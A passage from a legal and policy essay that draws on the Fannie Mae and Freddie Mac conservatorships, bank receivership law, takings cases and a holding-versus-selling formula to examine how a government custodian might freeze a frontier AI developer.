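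The dissent is most convincing when it argues that a conservator with no duty to succeed in restoring a firm may still be barred from doing the opposite. The majority's point about "may" answers the claim that the FHFA had to restore the companies, but it doesn't show that a conservator may do whatever it likes. On the facts, however, the majority had the better case. The companies were still doing what Congress had created them to do, and the statute contains no promise that their shareholders would share in the profits. The majority said that the amendment stayed within conservatorship, but did not say exactly where conservatorship ends.

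### The Supreme Court and the public's interest

In 2019 the full Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, revived a similar claim by other shareholders. The Supreme Court rejected it in June 2021, and all nine justices joined that part of the opinion.

Justice Alito's opinion begins closer to the dissent than to the D.C. Circuit's majority. He wrote that a conservator's actions "must be" necessary to make the firm sound and solvent, and appropriate to carry on its business and preserve its assets. He said the FHFA's mission as conservator was rehabilitation, and cited the Eighth Circuit's decision on the Minneapolis thrift. Someone who read only this passage could conclude that the common statement about conservators was correct.

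Under the opinion, the FHFA may also act in its own best interests, so it may rehabilitate a company in a way that is not best for that company, as long as this benefits the agency "and, by extension, the public it serves".

On that reading, the FHFA had a good enough reason for the Third Amendment. The companies had repeatedly borrowed to pay their dividends, the limit on the Treasury's commitment was about to return, and the Treasury's authority to buy more stock had expired in 2009. The FHFA could reasonably conclude that home buyers and lenders would be safer if the remaining money went only to cover losses. The shareholders' forecasts of better earnings were too speculative to require a different choice. The Court also rejected the suggestion that the companies should have let unpaid dividends accumulate. That would only have delayed the problem, because the dividend rate would have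 risen to 12 percent until they caught up in cash, and the Treasury's preference would have grown.

The Supreme Court acknowledged that under the amendment the companies could never build up their own capital, repay the Treasury or leave conservatorship. It's strange to call that rehabilitation if the word means restoring a firm's independence, but the term makes more sense if the aim was to restore the companies' service to the mortgage market.

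The common statement that a conservator must preserve the firm is therefore about half right. A conservator must aim to keep the business running, but it need not choose the best method, build up the firm's capital or return the firm to its owners. Courts will not review the conservator's business judgment as long as it stays within its powers.

The shareholders had also argued that the amendment was a step toward liquidation, which only a receiver could take. The Court answered that the amendment did not stop the companies from operating "at full steam", and that the evidence suggested they had done so. It cited the same mortgage purchases as the D.C. Circuit. By November 2020, Fannie Mae also held $163 billion of mortgages in its own portfolio, and Freddie Mac held $193 billion.

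The Court also held that the President must be free to remove the FHFA's Director at will, so an FHFA conservatorship can change direction after an election.

### If a conservator stopped the business

Neither ruling decides whether a conservator could close a firm's main business and keep everything else. If the FHFA had ordered Fannie Mae to buy no new mortgages for two years, while it collected payments on the old ones and kept its staff and systems ready, the courts could not have cited millions of new mortgages as proof that the firm was not being liquidated.

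The FHFA would still have a reasonable defense. The statute permits a conservator to preserve assets, and the D.C. Circuit refused to make any one goal mandatory or require a conservator to use its powers in a fixed order. The court accepted that a conservator could take a "wait-and-see view" of a firm's long-term condition. If new lending threatened heavy losses, a pause might be the best way to keep the firm solvent. Under the Supreme Court's reading, the FHFA could also consider whether a pause would benefit the public, even if the company would earn more by continuing to lend.

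The Third Amendment also required the companies to reduce the mortgages they held in their own portfolios by 15 percent a year instead of 10 percent, until each held no more than $250 billion, as Ginsburg described. The shareholders challenged the dividend, so the rulings don't settle whether a conservator could order such a reduction on its own. But they show that a firm can cut back one line of business under a conservator and still count as a going concern.

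The first argument against a full stop is that the conservator's clause joins carrying on the business and preserving the assets with "and", so a conservator who did only the second would be ignoring half of it. The Supreme Court repeated both parts when it explained what a conservator's actions "must be". A stop would also slowly amount to a liquidation. As homeowners repaid their old loans, Fannie Mae would shrink and its income would fall, until little was left to restart.

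A short pause with a plan for restarting would probably survive a challenge, but an indefinite stop to all new business probably would not, because it would be hard to say what the conservator was rehabilitating. A strong public reason for the stop would be of limited help. The Court treated the public's interest as grounds for choosing one form of rehabilitation over another, but it did not hold that a conservator could abandon rehabilitation for the public's benefit.

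If Congress copied the FHFA's wording into a law on AI, a conservator who ended training but left the paid service running would be in a fairly strong position, because the developer would still be a working business with customers and revenue. If the conservator shut down the service as well, the facts would look much more like the two-year stop at Fannie Mae. Relying on the present wording would be risky, and Congress could avoid the uncertainty by explicitly authorizing the stop.

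It is also unclear how far the FHFA cases apply to other conservators. The Supreme Court called the best-interests clause a distinctive feature of an FHFA conservatorship, but Brown had already pointed out that the FDIC's clause is nearly identical. An FDIC conservator could argue that it too may act in the interests of its agency and, through it, the public. A bank's owners would reply that the FDIC's clause also names depositors, and that the Court based its reasoning on the FHFA's role in the mortgage market. The opinion doesn't address the FDIC's clause, so a later court could accept either argument.

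Even a clear limit on the conservator's powers might do little to protect a firm during a freeze, because lawsuits take so long. Shareholders began challenging the Third Amendment in 2013, but the Supreme Court did not rule until June 2021. The FHFA and the Treasury had already replaced the dividend formula that January. A two-year freeze could end before the courts decided whether it was lawful.

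### What the shareholders eventually won

In 2017, the D.C. Circuit had sent some of the shareholders' contract claims back to the trial judge, because the bar on injunctions does not prevent claims for damages. After years of narrowing, only one claim was left, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) explained in a ruling after the trial. The shareholders claimed that the FHFA had breached the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a rule of contract law against acting arbitrarily or unreasonably in a way that deprives the other side of what it reasonably expected from the bargain.

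The first jury could not agree in 2022. A second jury found for the shareholders in 2023 and awarded them $612.4 million, which rose to $812 million with interest. The judge had allowed them to claim only the value their shares lost when the chance of any dividend disappeared, not the dividends they might eventually have received. They measured that loss by the $1.6 billion fall in the shares' value on the day of the announcement, and the jury awarded a little under 40 percent of it.

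On appeal, the FHFA argued that the Supreme Court had already found the amendment reasonable, so a jury could not find it arbitrary or unreasonable. Ginsburg, who had also been in the majority in 2017, rejected this in July 2026 because the Supreme Court had decided whether the FHFA had exceeded its statutory powers and had not considered a claim for contract damages. He also repeated a point from the 2017 decision that Congress let a conservator repudiate burdensome contracts, which suggests that the contracts it does not repudiate remain binding.

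The same court refused to let one group of shareholders seek $48 billion in restitution. Orrick's *D.C. Circuit affirms $812M judgment against FHFA over Net Worth Sweep* (2026) reports that the judges thought such an order would improperly interfere with the FHFA's authority as conservator. A conservator may therefore have to pay for breaking an agreement even when courts cannot make it reverse its decision.

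The award is unlikely to deter a conservator much. It equals about half of 1 percent of the extra $151.2 billion that the companies paid the Treasury. The two figures measure different losses, because the companies made the payments and the shareholders held only a claim to part of any future profits. Still, an agency expecting a similar award would have had little financial reason to reject the Third Amendment. In October 2026 the full appeals court declined to rehear the case, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Points To Recent Court Ruling And 2027–28 Ownership Review*.

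### Eighteen years in conservatorship

The conservatorships passed their eighteenth anniversary in September 2026. Judged by Lockhart's promise to return the companies to normal business, they have failed. The shareholders still receive no dividends, and the companies have never left the FHFA's control. The Treasury's preference has grown to roughly $388 billion, according to Asianet Newsable, more than twice what the companies had drawn by 2012. Much of the recent growth comes from the January 2021 agreement, which suspended cash dividends to the Treasury so that the companies could build capital, but added any increase in their net worth to the preference.

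The FHFA's Director, Bill Pulte, removed many of the companies' board members and made himself chairman of both, according to KIOS's *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky* (2026). The economist Simon Johnson, one of the directors he removed, considers the chairmanships legally dubious because federal law bars the FHFA's Director from holding a position at either company. The FHFA maintains that Pulte has the authority. Either way, a board that the conservator can replace and lead will not provide much independent oversight.

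The conservatorships have done well at keeping the mortgage market running. The two companies still support roughly 70 percent of U.S. home loans. They took about 7.26 million actions to prevent foreclosures between September 2008 and September 2025, including 2.8 million permanent changes to loan terms, according to The MortgagePoint's *FHFA Q3 Analysis Discloses Foreclosure Prevention, Refinance Trends & More* (2025). Only 0.55 percent of their loans were seriously overdue, compared with 1.61 percent across the industry. This comparison somewhat overstates their performance because the industry figure includes government programs that accept riskier borrowers, and nobody can know how many foreclosures a different custodian would have prevented.

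The mandate was probably good at keeping the business alive but poor at ending the government's control. No deadline forces a decision, and the existing arrangement works well enough that no politician has to act this year. Every way of ending the conservatorship would also anger somebody. KIOS reports that Congress and successive administrations put off the decision because they disagreed about the method and feared damaging the housing market. If investors doubted that the government would rescue the companies in another crisis, they would want higher returns on mortgage securities, and borrowers would probably pay more. Policymakers could keep a government guarantee and charge the companies for it, but as Delouya noted, borrowers might bear that cost too.

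An AI developer could get stuck in conservatorship for similar reasons. A long conservatorship would allow a freeze to last, which is an advantage over receivership. But the officials in charge would have to approve a restart that could go badly, and renewing the conservatorship would be much less risky for them.

Pascus reported in November 2026 that the Trump administration's attempt to end the arrangement had collapsed. The attempt began in August 2025 with plans to sell up to $30 billion of preferred shares in the two companies, according to *Why Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for the First Time Aren’t on Power Finance* (Coen, 2026). In June 2026 the President gave Pulte a second job as acting director of national intelligence, and analysts doubted that he would have time for the sale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in October that the administration expected to address the companies'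 ownership in 2027 or 2028 and would give priority to keeping mortgage costs down. Coen had warned in April that new capital rules could delay a sale beyond January 2029, when the conservatorships would be more than 20 years old.

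## What happens to contracts, owners and creditors

The FHFA had to pay damages for breaking its agreement with Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's shareholders, but conservators and receivers can both get out of most contracts more cheaply. They can repudiate a burdensome contract, which means dropping it and leaving the other party a limited claim for damages. Conservators and receivers differ more in what they do to the firm's owners and creditors, and in how long they can keep others from canceling contracts with the firm.

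### How a custodian drops a contract

Under section 4617 of the U.S. Code, whose rules on contracts closely follow the FDIC's, repudiation takes four steps:

1. The custodian decides that a contract or lease is burdensome. The FHFA makes this decision in its "sole discretion".
2. The custodian also decides that dropping the contract will help it manage the firm's affairs in an orderly way.
3. It does both within a "reasonable period" after its appointment. The statute does not say how long that is. When Congress wrote the rule for banks in 1989, the House and the President wanted a limit of 90 days, but the Senate's more flexible version became law.
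4. The other party claims its losses from the firm.

A contract can be burdensome simply because the custodian no longer needs it. The Second Circuit's *1185 Ave. of Americas Associates v. Resolution Trust Corp* (1994) concerned a thrift called Ensign, whose headquarters occupied a floor of a Manhattan office building under a lease running until 1999. As conservator, the Resolution Trust Corporation used the office and kept the lease. It later sold the thrift to seven institutions and became receiver. The buyer with an option to take over the lease declined, so the agency repudiated the lease.

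The landlord objected that the agency had never formally found the lease burdensome. The court required no formal finding and considered $7 million in future rent for an office the receiver could not use plainly a burden. On that reasoning, a custodian who halted an AI developer's training could drop contracts for computers that the developer had needed for training before the halt.

Custodians can also drop contracts that a firm made to protect its insiders if regulators took over. CenTrust, a Miami savings bank, had set aside more than $11 million for its directors' and officers' legal costs. In April 1989, three weeks after regulators warned that CenTrust was severely troubled, it extended the fund to cover judgments against them and agreed not to cancel the arrangement for three years after a regulatory takeover. The Resolution Trust Corporation became conservator in February 1990 and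 repudiated the agreement two days later.

The Eleventh Circuit's *Gibson v. Resolution Trust Corporation* (1995) upheld the repudiation. The agency had paid the lawyers' outstanding bills and owed nothing for work they had not yet done. The directors could not claim they had reasonably relied on the agreement, because their counsel had warned them the government might repudiate it, and the law presumes that people in a regulated business know the regulations.

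An AI developer might similarly promise to give a partner a copy of its model weights if the government ever took control. A custodian with the same powers could probably repudiate the promise before the developer handed over the copy, but repudiating it afterward would not get the copy back.

The other party's claim depends on the kind of contract:

| Contract | What the other party can claim |
|---|---|
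| Most contracts | Direct losses, measured at the date of the custodian's appointment |
| Lease with the firm as tenant | Rent until the custodian mails notice or the repudiation takes effect, whichever is later, plus any earlier unpaid rent |
| Lease of land or buildings with the firm as landlord | The tenant may stay, pay the rent and deduct losses from anything the firm stops providing |
| Services | Full payment for work the custodian accepts after its appointment, plus a claim for earlier unpaid work |
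| Swaps and similar financial contracts | Losses that include the normal cost of replacing the contract |

For most contracts, direct losses exclude lost profits and punitive damages. Suppose a supplier spent $2 million on equipment that only this customer can use, and expected $5 million in profit over the rest of the contract. It could probably claim the $2 million but not the $5 million.

A custodian can also accept services for months, pay the agreed price and then repudiate the contract. In a freeze, this would let the custodian keep security staff or data storage without committing to the full term.

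### A second chance to repudiate

Midwest Federal, the Minneapolis thrift with the nineteen overpriced branch leases, had taken on nearly all the risk of the deal. It lent the investors the whole purchase price, agreed not to pursue them personally for repayment, and set its own rent high enough to cover their loan payments. The rent was about $4.2 million a year, more than five times the market rate, so similar space should have cost less than $840,000.

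The thrift's managers under the conservatorship knew by May 1989 that the leases were doing serious harm. In December the Resolution Trust Corporation warned the investors that it might repudiate the leases, and it tried to negotiate terms that would let the branches stay open. Meanwhile it paid the full rent, which came to roughly $3.9 million more than the market rate over the fourteen months between its appointment as conservator and the repudiation.

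The agency repudiated the leases 24 days after it became receiver, effective at the end of February 1991. The investors could collect rent until then, but nothing for the rest of the leases. A trial judge ruled that the repudiation came too late, because the reasonable period for repudiating had begun when the agency became conservator.

In *Resolution Trust Corporation v. Cedarminn Building Limited Partnership*, the appeals court reversed that ruling. The statute gives a "conservator or receiver" a reasonable period after "such appointment". The court accepted that this could mean one period or two, and chose two mainly because a conservator may need a branch that a receiver would close. With only one period, a conservator would have to judge each lease as if the business were about to close, while still running it.

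The court also described a Massachusetts case in which a conservator took over two leases. The conservator repudiated the lease on an unused property within a month. It kept the lease on the building it was working from until the bank went into receivership, and repudiated that lease nearly six months after the first.

The Manhattan landlord objected that an agency could change its title whenever it wanted another chance to repudiate. The Second Circuit replied that there was no evidence of abuse in that case, and compared the two offices to bankruptcy trustees. A Chapter 7 trustee who takes over from a Chapter 11 trustee gets a new 60 days to accept or reject contracts, even if the original 60 have passed.

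The comparison supports the court's reading of the statute, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A bankruptcy judge oversees both trustees, whereas a banking agency can often move a firm from conservatorship to receivership without a judge's approval. Reappointment to the same office may not give an agency a new period. A federal trial court in Florida held that an agency appointed receiver twice had only one reasonable period, counted from its first appointment, but the Eighth Circuit left that question open.

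The Eighth Circuit relied partly on the rule that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a rule the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. The result would probably still hold without that rule. The Second Circuit gave the agency less deference, because several agencies administered the statute, and still found two periods to be the more reasonable reading.

Giving a receiver a fresh period to drop contracts would suit a freeze of uncertain length. A conservator could keep the contracts needed for a restart, and a receiver could still drop them if the restart never came. This would hurt the developer's suppliers, because they could not rely on a contract even after a conservator had honored it for a year.

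### Whether the other side can cancel

Many contracts let one party cancel if the other becomes insolvent or comes under official control. Section 4617 lets a conservator or receiver enforce a contract despite such a clause, with narrow exceptions such as directors' liability insurance. Without this power, a firm's suppliers could shut it down by canceling their contracts as soon as a conservator was appointed to preserve it.

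Nobody may cancel a contract with the firm, demand early repayment or seize its property without the custodian's consent for 45 days after a conservator's appointment, or 90 days after a receiver's. This stay also covers cancellation for reasons such as unpaid bills. It applies automatically, whereas the custodian has to request a pause in lawsuits, which can last up to the same number of days.

Suppose a custodian takes over on March 1 and stops paying a computing supplier. The supplier could cancel for nonpayment after April 15 if the custodian is a conservator, or after May 30 if it is a receiver. Even after those dates, it could not cancel merely because the custodian had taken over. The stay doesn't excuse the custodian from paying, so the supplier could also claim the money it is owed.

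A conservator gets a shorter stay than a receiver, even though the conservator is trying to keep the business alive. Congress may have assumed that a conservator would keep paying the bills, while a receiver would need time to find buyers for the contracts. That assumption could be wrong in a freeze, because the developer would have less revenue and still need its suppliers. If a receiver later replaced the conservator, a new 90-day stay would begin, but suppliers could cancel for nonpayment between the two stays.

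Swaps, repurchase agreements and similar financial contracts follow different rules. The other party can end one because a receiver has taken over, but it has to wait until 5 p.m. on the next business day. It loses that right if the receiver transfers the contract to another firm and gives notice by then. Under a conservator, the other party can't end the contract merely because of the appointment, but it can for an ordinary default such as a missed payment. A firm with many of these contracts could therefore lose most of them within two days of entering receivership, but keep them in conservatorship as long as it didn't default.

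### What the owners keep

Under a conservator, shareholders lose their votes but keep their shares, which they can still sell or hold in the hope of a recovery.

A receiver's appointment ends the shareholders' claims on the firm's assets and charter, except for their right to payment. A successor company takes on no obligations to them, so they have no automatic stake in it. If the firm is insolvent, shareholders usually receive nothing.

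The owners' right to payment could be worth a great deal if a solvent firm went into receivership. But they would get only what remained of the sale proceeds after the creditors were paid, and no share of later earnings. Much of a young AI developer's value lies in profits investors expect years from now, and a buyer might discount those heavily if the government had just halted the company's research.

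### How creditors get paid

Creditors of a firm in conservatorship are still owed money by an operating company, and they don't have to file claims with the conservator. In a receivership they have to go through a formal process:

1. The receiver publishes a notice that gives creditors at least 90 days to file claims. It repeats the notice after about one month and two months, and writes to the creditors listed in the firm's books.
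2. The receiver has 180 days from the filing of each claim to accept or reject it, unless the creditor agrees in writing to wait longer.
3. If the receiver rejects the claim or runs out of time, the creditor has 60 days to sue.

A creditor who files on the last day of a 90-day notice, waits the full 180 days and sues on the last day allowed will reach a court after about 330 days. Missing the deadline to file or to sue generally ends the claim for good. Creditors can use a faster route if they have security, meaning a legal right to particular property if the firm doesn't pay, and say that delay would cause them irreparable harm. The FHFA's Director has 90 days to decide whether to allow these claims or send them back to the ordinary process.

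Secured creditors keep their rights in their collateral, unless they obtained those rights to defraud others or in anticipation of the firm's insolvency. If the collateral is worth less than the debt, the receiver can treat the shortfall as an unsecured claim. The receiver pays its own expenses before unsecured claims, then pays ordinary creditors, creditors who agreed to rank below them, and shareholders, in that order.

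Suppose the sale of a firm raises $50 billion, the receiver's expenses are $2 billion, and ordinary creditors are owed $80 billion. The remaining $48 billion would pay those creditors 60 cents on the dollar, and lower-ranking claimants would get nothing. The supplier with the $2 million claim would receive $1.2 million. If it had also provided services that the receiver accepted after taking over, it would collect the full price for those, because they count as expenses of the receivership.

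The receiver normally has to treat similar creditors alike, but it may pay some of them more if this would raise the value of the assets or reduce losses. For example, it might pay a supplier in full because a successor entity couldn't operate without that supplier. The other creditors must still get at least what they would have received if the receiver had liquidated the firm without a successor. That amount is also the most they can demand, even if the successor does well.

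### When the owners could demand compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Shares in an insolvent firm may be worth little, but the owners of a profitable AI developer could claim a very large sum.

The best precedent for owners is the government's seizure of Pewee Coal's mine in 1943. On May 1, the government seized most of the country's coal mines to prevent a national strike. Pewee's managers had to run the mine as government agents, with an American flag flying and signs declaring it United States property. The mine had lost $36,128.96 by the time the seizure ended on October 12. A lower court awarded the company $2,241.26, the part of the loss that it attributed to government operation. Most of the award was for extra pay that the miners received under a War Labor Board decision.

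All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) that the government had taken the mine, but they disagreed about what it owed. Justice Black wrote for four of them that a government that operates a business should receive the profits and bear the losses, even if the owner would have lost more without the seizure. Four others would have awarded nothing, because the company had not shown that the seizure made it worse off. Justice Reed cast the deciding vote to compensate the company, on the narrower ground that the government should pay only for losses caused by its own actions. He worried about the cost of taking over railroads and mines that had been losing money for years.

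The case therefore gives only limited support for requiring the government to cover all of a seized firm's losses. But even Reed's test could make a freeze expensive. Pewee's losses were mostly unrelated to the seizure, whereas a frozen developer's losses would result largely from the custodian's order to stop.

Pewee asked only for its operating losses. According to Black, the usual measure of compensation is the reasonable value of using the property during the seizure. Reed doubted that anyone could calculate this for a working railroad when nobody knew how long the seizure would last. He noted that the government had dealt with the problem in the First World War by guaranteeing the railroads' earnings. Congress could similarly write a compensation formula into a law on AI custody, although a court could still find that it paid too little.

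The government may owe nothing if it orders a business to stop but doesn't take it over. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, hoping to save equipment and free skilled miners to dig copper and other metals needed for the war. Owners had seven days to stop breaking new ore and 60 days to stop everything except the minimum work needed to maintain buildings and machinery and keep the workings safe. The order exempted small mines and stayed in force until June 1945. It was close to a freeze, because production stopped but the owners could keep the mines ready to reopen.

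Six mining companies sued for compensation. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected their claims because the government had never occupied or used the mines, and because the companies' losses were incidental to lawful wartime regulation. The government had estimated that losing the case could cost it between $30 million and $60 million.

Together, the coal and gold cases give the government a financial reason to leave a developer's managers in charge and order them to stop, because putting in a custodian to enforce the same halt could turn a regulation into a taking. Relying heavily on the gold case would be risky, however. The Court emphasized that the restrictions were temporary and served the war effort, so an indefinite halt in peacetime would be harder to defend.

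Custody of a financial firm usually leads to a different result. In *Fairholme Funds, Inc. v. United States* (2022), shareholders challenged the Third Amendment, in which the FHFA agreed to send the companies' profits to the Treasury. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in many claims for money against the federal government, held that the FHFA had acted as part of the government when it made that agreement, so shareholders could sue the United States. But the court dismissed the claims shareholders brought on their own behalf, because their complaint was that the companies had paid too much, which was an injury to the companies.

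Another shareholder, Andrew Barrett, sued on the companies' behalf and lost for a different reason. The court held that because the 2008 law allowed the FHFA to place the companies in conservatorship, they had no right to exclude the government from their property, and therefore no property interest on which to base a claim. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in January 2023, according to SCOTUSblog's *Fairholme Funds, Inc. v. United States*.

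Later that year, the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not sell a home for unpaid taxes and keep the money left over after the debt and costs. It warned that a government can't avoid paying compensation by passing a law that denies a traditional property right. In *Fisher v. United States*, other Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac shareholders argued that the 2008 law had done this, but the Federal Circuit disagreed. It had already held in 1992 and 1994 that a bank or thrift can't exclude regulators when they could lawfully put it under a custodian. In the 1992 decision, it explained this as a consequence of choosing to operate in a regulated business. Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's boards had also consented to the conservatorships.

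This reasoning would fit AI developers poorly, at least at first. They built their businesses when no law let a regulator place them under a custodian, so a new custody law would take away the right they had always had to exclude the government. A court might well treat them more like the coal company than like Fannie Mae. Suppliers could make a similar argument if a custodian repudiated contracts signed before the law existed, since they had no reason to expect that a custodian could do so.

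The government's position would be stronger against a developer founded after the law took effect, or one whose board had consented to custody. Even then, the Federal Circuit's older cases apply only when the government could lawfully appoint a custodian. If the government took over a developer without meeting the grounds in the statute, the owners could still argue that they had the right to keep it out.

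## What liquidation loses and what waiting costs

Creditors and owners can lose money under either mandate. When a receiver sells a firm's assets separately, creditors and owners lose any extra value the assets had together as a working business. When a conservator keeps the firm intact, they bear the cost of waiting, and the firm may be worth less by the end.

### Where the going-concern surplus comes from

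The going-concern surplus is the value of a working business minus what its assets would fetch if sold off. A hypothetical AI developer might be worth $100 billion if it could restart today, while its assets would sell for only $40 billion. A receiver who broke up the firm would lose the entire $60 billion surplus.

Part of the surplus is in the staff. A receiver can sell chips and code, but rivals can hire the engineers one at a time without paying the firm anything. Some of what the engineers know is also missing from the records, perhaps including why a training run failed at certain settings or which test results to distrust. A buyer who got the code without these people would repeat some of their mistakes.

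Customers add to the surplus because they have built and tested their own software around the developer's models, which makes switching inconvenient. Their loyalty is worth little to a buyer who can't offer the same service. The assets also depend on each other. Model weights earn money only with the software that serves them and the chips that run it, and a data center designed for one company's training system may be less useful to anyone else.

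A sale can also bring a low price because of who can bid. *Asset Allocation in Bankruptcy* (Bernstein, Colonnelli and Iverson, 2019) reviews reasons why assets may not reach their best user: they may suit only the firm that owned them, few others may want them, or the likeliest users may be short of money. All of these could apply to frontier model weights. Only a few companies could build on them, and those companies already have very large computing bills.

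Some firms have no surplus to protect. A shop that loses money on every sale may be worth more closed, and a conservator who kept it open would use up assets that creditors could have recovered.

### Failed banks and their buyers

A receiver can keep much of the surplus by selling a business whole. The 412 bank failures that the FDIC handled from 1985 to 1988 give some idea of how much this matters. *The Losses Realized in Bank Failures* (James, 1991) compared the book value of the banks' assets with what the FDIC recovered. Losses averaged 30 percent of a bank's assets, and the direct expenses of closing a bank averaged 10 percent.

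On that average, a bank with $1 billion in assets on its books would lose about $300 million. Some of this loss exists before the bank closes, because a failed bank has usually made bad loans and may still list them at too high a value. James therefore also compared assets that the FDIC kept with assets that examiners had rated similar in quality but another bank took over. He found a significant difference in value, and losses were smaller when more of the assets went to the acquiring bank.

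This fits the idea that a loan is worth more to a working bank, whose staff can keep in touch with the borrower. But the acquiring banks may have noticed problems that the examiners' ratings missed and left the worst loans with the FDIC. Some of the difference could therefore reflect the quality of the loans rather than who held them.

Selling a bank doesn't prevent large losses either. *Selling Failed Banks*, a later article in the *Journal of Finance*, found that the FDIC lost an average of 28 percent of assets on these sales. Failed banks mostly went to nearby banks with similar businesses, but when those banks lacked capital, the buyer was usually farther away and less similar. The best-suited buyers were sometimes willing to pay more than they could afford, which explains part of the FDIC's losses.

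A receiver selling a frontier AI developer would face the same problem with fewer bidders. If a freeze also covered rival developers, they could not use the weights for new training and would bid less.

### What happens to assets after a liquidation

Companies that liquidate are often in worse shape than companies that reorganize, so in a simple comparison, problems that came before liquidation could look like its effects. Bernstein and colleagues avoided this by using the random assignment of Chapter 11 cases to judges within each local court office. Some judges convert far more cases to Chapter 7 than others, so two similar firms can end up in different procedures because they got different judges.

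Bernstein and colleagues followed 129,000 business locations belonging to 28,000 firms that filed for Chapter 11 from 1992 to 2005. Courts converted about 40 percent of the cases to Chapter 7. By matching addresses in Census Bureau records, the researchers could tell whether anyone was using a location five years later, even if a shoe factory had replaced a maker of car parts.

Liquidation made a location 17.4 percentage points less likely to be in use after five years. It also reduced average employment there by about 34 percent, though this estimate is much less precise, and the data are consistent with almost no effect.

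The effects behind these averages differed sharply between local markets. Where a building had few potential users, liquidation reduced the chance that it was in use by 32.4 percentage points. Where there were many potential users, liquidation made no measurable difference, because new businesses moved in. Access to loans also mattered. Liquidation did lasting harm where small businesses received a low share of local lending, but had no clear effect where they received a high share.

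Bernstein and colleagues also considered the opposite possibility, that reorganization leaves assets with failing firms when others could use them better. If so, liquidation should have increased building use in markets with many potential users, but they found no evidence that it did.

The study measured the use of real estate, not what creditors recovered, and its results mostly concern small and medium-sized firms. Only 13 percent of firms with more than 1,000 employees moved to Chapter 7, and the choice of judge had no clear influence on whether they did. The study is still a good reason to worry about selling a frontier developer's assets, because liquidation did the most harm where few others could use the property left behind.

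However, reorganization didn't save most of the original businesses. After five years, the bankrupt firms still operated only 26 percent of the locations that had stayed in Chapter 11, compared with 59 percent for ordinary businesses in the same counties. A custodian who avoids liquidation improves the odds for the assets, but the firm may still disappear.

### IndyMac's eight months in conservatorship

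IndyMac, a mortgage lender, failed in July 2008. The FDIC moved most of its business to a new thrift, IndyMac Federal, which it ran as conservator for eight months while looking for a buyer.

The expected cost of IndyMac's failure to the deposit insurance fund rose over time. The FDIC first estimated $4 billion to $8 billion, and later $8.9 billion (Calculated Risk, 2009, *FDIC Closes Sale of Indymac, Loses $10.7 billion*). When the FDIC announced a buyer, it expected to lose $8.5 billion to $9.4 billion, including $341.4 million in fees for repaying loans early. By the time the sale closed in March 2009, the estimate was $10.7 billion (FDIC, 2009).

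That last figure covers the whole failure, including bad loans that IndyMac made long before the FDIC arrived. The thrift's $2.6 billion loss in the last quarter of 2008 is closer to the cost of waiting. American Banker called IndyMac a $26 billion thrift, so the loss equals about 10 percent of its assets, or a little over 3 percent a month.

Even this number probably overstates what the FDIC could have saved by selling sooner. The FDIC blamed the quarter's loss on the falling real estate market, and house prices would have fallen no matter who owned the loans. A buyer in July would have wanted a discount for that risk, and in the autumn of 2008 few banks had spare capital.

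The conservatorship kept a working business together. All 33 branches reopened under the buyer, OneWest, the day after the sale, and OneWest agreed to continue the FDIC's program of easing loan terms for struggling homeowners. It took over all the deposits and about $20.7 billion of assets, at a discount of $4.7 billion. But the FDIC was still exposed to losses on a pool of loans. According to American Banker, the buyers would cover 20 percent of those losses, and the FDIC would bear most of the losses beyond that.

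### A formula for holding or selling

A custodian who expects a freeze to last T months can compare the value of holding the firm with the price of selling its assets today. Holding is worth:

p·G·(1−d)^T + (1−p)·L·(1−d)^T − c·T

| Symbol | Meaning | Example firm |
|---|---|---|
| G | Value of the business if it could restart now | $100 billion |
| L | What its assets would bring in a sale now | $40 billion |
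| d | Share of value lost each month | 5 percent |
| c | Cost of holding the firm for a month | $1 billion |
| p | Chance that the government allows a restart after T months | 0.5 |

If the government allows a restart, the claimants (the firm's creditors and owners) have a business worth G, reduced by T months of decay. Otherwise the custodian sells the assets for L, reduced in the same way. The formula weights each outcome by its probability and subtracts the bills.

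Over a six-month freeze, the monthly factor of 0.95 compounds to about 0.735. The chance of a restart contributes 0.5 × $100 billion × 0.735, or $36.8 billion, and the chance of a later sale contributes 0.5 × $40 billion × 0.735, or $14.7 billion. After $6 billion in costs, holding is worth about $45.5 billion, $5.5 billion more than selling now.

| Length of freeze | Expected value before costs | Holding costs | Value of holding | Compared with selling now |
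|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $60.0 billion | $3 billion | $57.0 billion | +$17.0 billion |
| 6 months | $51.5 billion | $6 billion | $45.5 billion | +$5.5 billion |
| 7 months | $48.9 billion | $7 billion | $41.9 billion | +$1.9 billion |
| 8 months | $46.4 billion | $8 billion | $38.4 billion | −$1.6 billion |
| 12 months | $37.8 billion | $12 billion | $25.8 billion | −$14.2 billion |
| 24 months | $20.4 billion | $24 billion | −$3.6 billion | −$43.6 billion |

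Holding becomes worth less than an immediate sale between months 7 and 8. With a better chance of a restart, holding would remain worthwhile for longer. The chance must be at least 38 percent for holding to beat selling in a six-month freeze, and 94 percent in a 12-month freeze. If the freeze lasts 13 months or more, the claimants would do better with an immediate sale even if a restart were certain.

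A custodian who is still waiting in month 8 may do better to hold than to sell. By then the $8 billion is gone, and the assets would bring only about $26.5 billion. If the government is due to decide in month 9, with the same 50 percent chance of a restart, holding for one more month is worth about $43.1 billion. The table is a guide for the first day, when the custodian still has the full $40 billion to lose.

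This creates a trap for custodians who extend a freeze one month at a time. Suppose the government keeps promising a decision next month, and each time the custodian believes there is a 50 percent chance of a restart. On the example firm's figures, the custodian would choose waiting over selling every month until month 64. By then it would have spent $64 billion to hold assets that would sell for about $1.5 billion. A real custodian would stop sooner, but the same reasoning could make a freeze last much longer than anyone would have accepted at the start.

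### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that everyone knows how long the freeze will last and that its length doesn't affect the chance of a restart. A government that has kept a developer closed for two years may well be less likely to reopen it, which would make long freezes even worse for the claimants.

The formula uses one decay rate for every month and for both the business and its separate assets, but chips lose value fairly steadily, while a research team could break up in a week if its leaders left together. The formula also counts an even chance of $100 billion or nothing as equal to a certain $50 billion, though most lenders would take the certain money. It leaves out interest.

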